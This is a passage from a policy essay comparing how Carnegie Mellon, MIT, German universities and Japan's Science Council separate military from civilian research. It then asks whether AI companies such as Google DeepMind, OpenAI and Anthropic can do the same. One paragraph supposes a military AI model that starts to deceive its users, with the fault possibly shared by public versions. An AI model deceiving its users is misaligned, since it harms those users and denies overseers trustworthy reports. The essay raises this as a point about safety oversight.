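The university also distinguishes weapons research, which it says it does not do, from other military research. The hardest case for this distinction is the Crusher, a 6.5-ton driverless vehicle that its National Robotics Engineering Center unveiled in 2006. The Army and DARPA had spent $35 million on it by then, and it could carry more than 8,000 pounds of payload and armour. The centre's director predicted in Carnegie Mellon Today's *Carnegie Mellon's National Robotics Engineering Center Unveils Futuristic Unmanned Ground Combat Vehicles* that vehicles like it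 would first serve in convoys or support roles, and later in "tactical roles". Widder and colleagues write that the university still counted the Crusher as non-weapons research because nobody at the university had built a weapon onto it.

This position has some merit. An army needs vehicles to carry food and fuel as well as guns, and the university suggested that the technology could also be useful in farming and mining. A company that makes army lorries is not usually called an arms manufacturer. But the Crusher came out of a programme for unmanned ground combat vehicles, so its engineers had reason to expect that somebody might arm it.

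They also had a recent example in the Gladiator, a smaller robot vehicle that the same centre had developed for the Marines. A photograph in the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2005) shows Marines with a Gladiator carrying a machine gun and rockets in June 2003, eight months before the university's team completed its own prototype. A rule that only bars a laboratory from attaching weapons still allows it to do all the other work on an armed vehicle.

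MIT's test would probably have allowed the Crusher too, for a different reason. The centre's director said the Crusher was not being designed for production, so it was not intended for deployment as a weapon. A better test would be based on what the sponsor plans to do with the results. That would require the university to judge the purpose of each project, which it has avoided. Students who met its head of research in 2018 got the impression that his office checked where classified research took place, not whether it was moral.

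The CREATE Lab, a robotics group at Carnegie Mellon, forbids military funding. Its director, Illah Nourbakhsh, told PublicSource that he did not want the university to impose rules about defence money on everyone, and that many of his colleagues could not afford to turn it down. His group shows that a civilian unit can survive inside a university that receives a great deal of military money, at least when its leader can raise funds elsewhere.

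### Civil clauses and Japan

Some German universities have gone further and adopted civil clauses, which commit them to research for peaceful or civilian purposes. The University of Bremen adopted an early one in 1986. Because a civil clause concerns the purpose of research, it can exclude an unclassified project that MIT or Stanford would have allowed. It is also harder to apply, since a better battery could be used in a car or a submarine. The clauses have lost some political support since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and Bavaria banned them at its public universities in 2024.

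German universities also give up far less money by adopting a civil clause than American universities would. Subrata Ghoshroy, a research affiliate at MIT, told PublicSource that the German state spends less on military research than the American government does, and that Germany's peace and student movements are stronger.

The Science Council of Japan, which represents the country's scientists, declared in 1950 and 1967 that they should not do research for war. It reaffirmed those declarations in 2017, after the defence ministry had begun to offer grants to universities. Its main worry was that officials would interfere in the research and restrict publication. In the 2017 statement, the council asked universities to review proposals for military research on technical and ethical grounds, but it did not forbid anyone to apply and had no power to enforce the reviews. In 2022 it acknowledged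 that research with military uses could not be neatly separated from research without them. Under a law passed in 2025, the council becomes a corporation outside the government in October 2026. The law did not repeal the 2017 statement, but because the statement was never binding, its influence depends on whether the reorganised council continues to defend it.

### One model for every customer

MIT could give up Draper Laboratory because Draper's work on missile guidance and the university's other research, such as chemistry, did not depend on each other. An AI company can separate its military work less easily because it spends most of its effort on a general-purpose model, which it then adapts for banks, schools and armies.

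OpenAI and Google have government units, OpenAI for Government and Google Public Sector, and Anthropic has a separate family of models called Claude Gov. A separate unit can protect disclosure quite well, because cleared engineers handle the classified networks and everyone else can talk about their work without asking the Pentagon. It can also protect the research agenda, as long as the military's test data and requests stay inside the unit.

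A separate military unit does much less for staff who object to military work. A roboticist at Carnegie Mellon could refuse to work on the Crusher, an unmanned military vehicle, and build farm machinery instead. An AI company can excuse a researcher from adapting its model for a targeting system, but if she improves the main model, the military version will probably improve too.

A company could give a copy of its model to a separate military unit and let the two versions develop independently. Civilian researchers would then contribute nothing more to the military version. But AI has been improving so fast that the copy would soon be out of date, and the Pentagon wants current models. The unit would have to train new models itself at enormous cost, in effect becoming a second AI company.

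Selling the unit would not solve this problem either, because the buyer would need a licence for each new model. The company could write limits on military use into the licence, like the covenants that Stanford's committee proposed, but the Pentagon would probably object to them as it objected to Anthropic's. Without such limits, the company would earn money from military work it did not control, as Stanford did after selling SRI. Unlike Stanford, it would also still be supplying the technology.

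Separation can also keep safety researchers from learning about faults that matter to their work, a problem the universities did not have. If a guidance system failed at Draper, nobody in MIT's chemistry department needed to know. But if a military version of an AI model starts to deceive its users, the public version may have the same fault, because both come from the same training. Safety researchers without clearances might never hear about the military model's fault. An AI company therefore needs some cleared safety staff who work on both military and public models and can pass on at least a general warning, which makes the separation less complete.

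A company could still copy the reporting requirement in Carnegie Mellon's policy. Each year, the university's research council must list every restricted project, with its sponsor and funding, and report to the faculty and students on the overall effect. An AI company could give its staff a similar list of military contracts, leaving out anything classified. Such a list would have shown Google's staff the agreements already in force, though not the negotiations of April 2026.

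The most ambitious attempt at separation in the AI industry was the promise against military use that DeepMind's founders reportedly obtained when they sold the company to Google in 2014. The terms are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the promise was legally binding or how long it was supposed to last. It was practical at the time because DeepMind was a research laboratory with its own projects, such as software that learned to play games, and Google could sell other products to the military without using DeepMind's work.

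DeepMind never got the separate legal structure it wanted. In 2023 Google merged it with its other main AI research group, and the combined Google DeepMind took charge of Gemini, the model that Google now sells to almost everyone. After that, Google could keep the promise only by withholding its most important AI product from the military. The merger did not force Google to sign the classified agreement of April 2026, but it made the promise much harder to keep, because a condition on DeepMind's technology now applied to most of Google's AI business. The founders also no longer had a separate company that they could refuse to sell.
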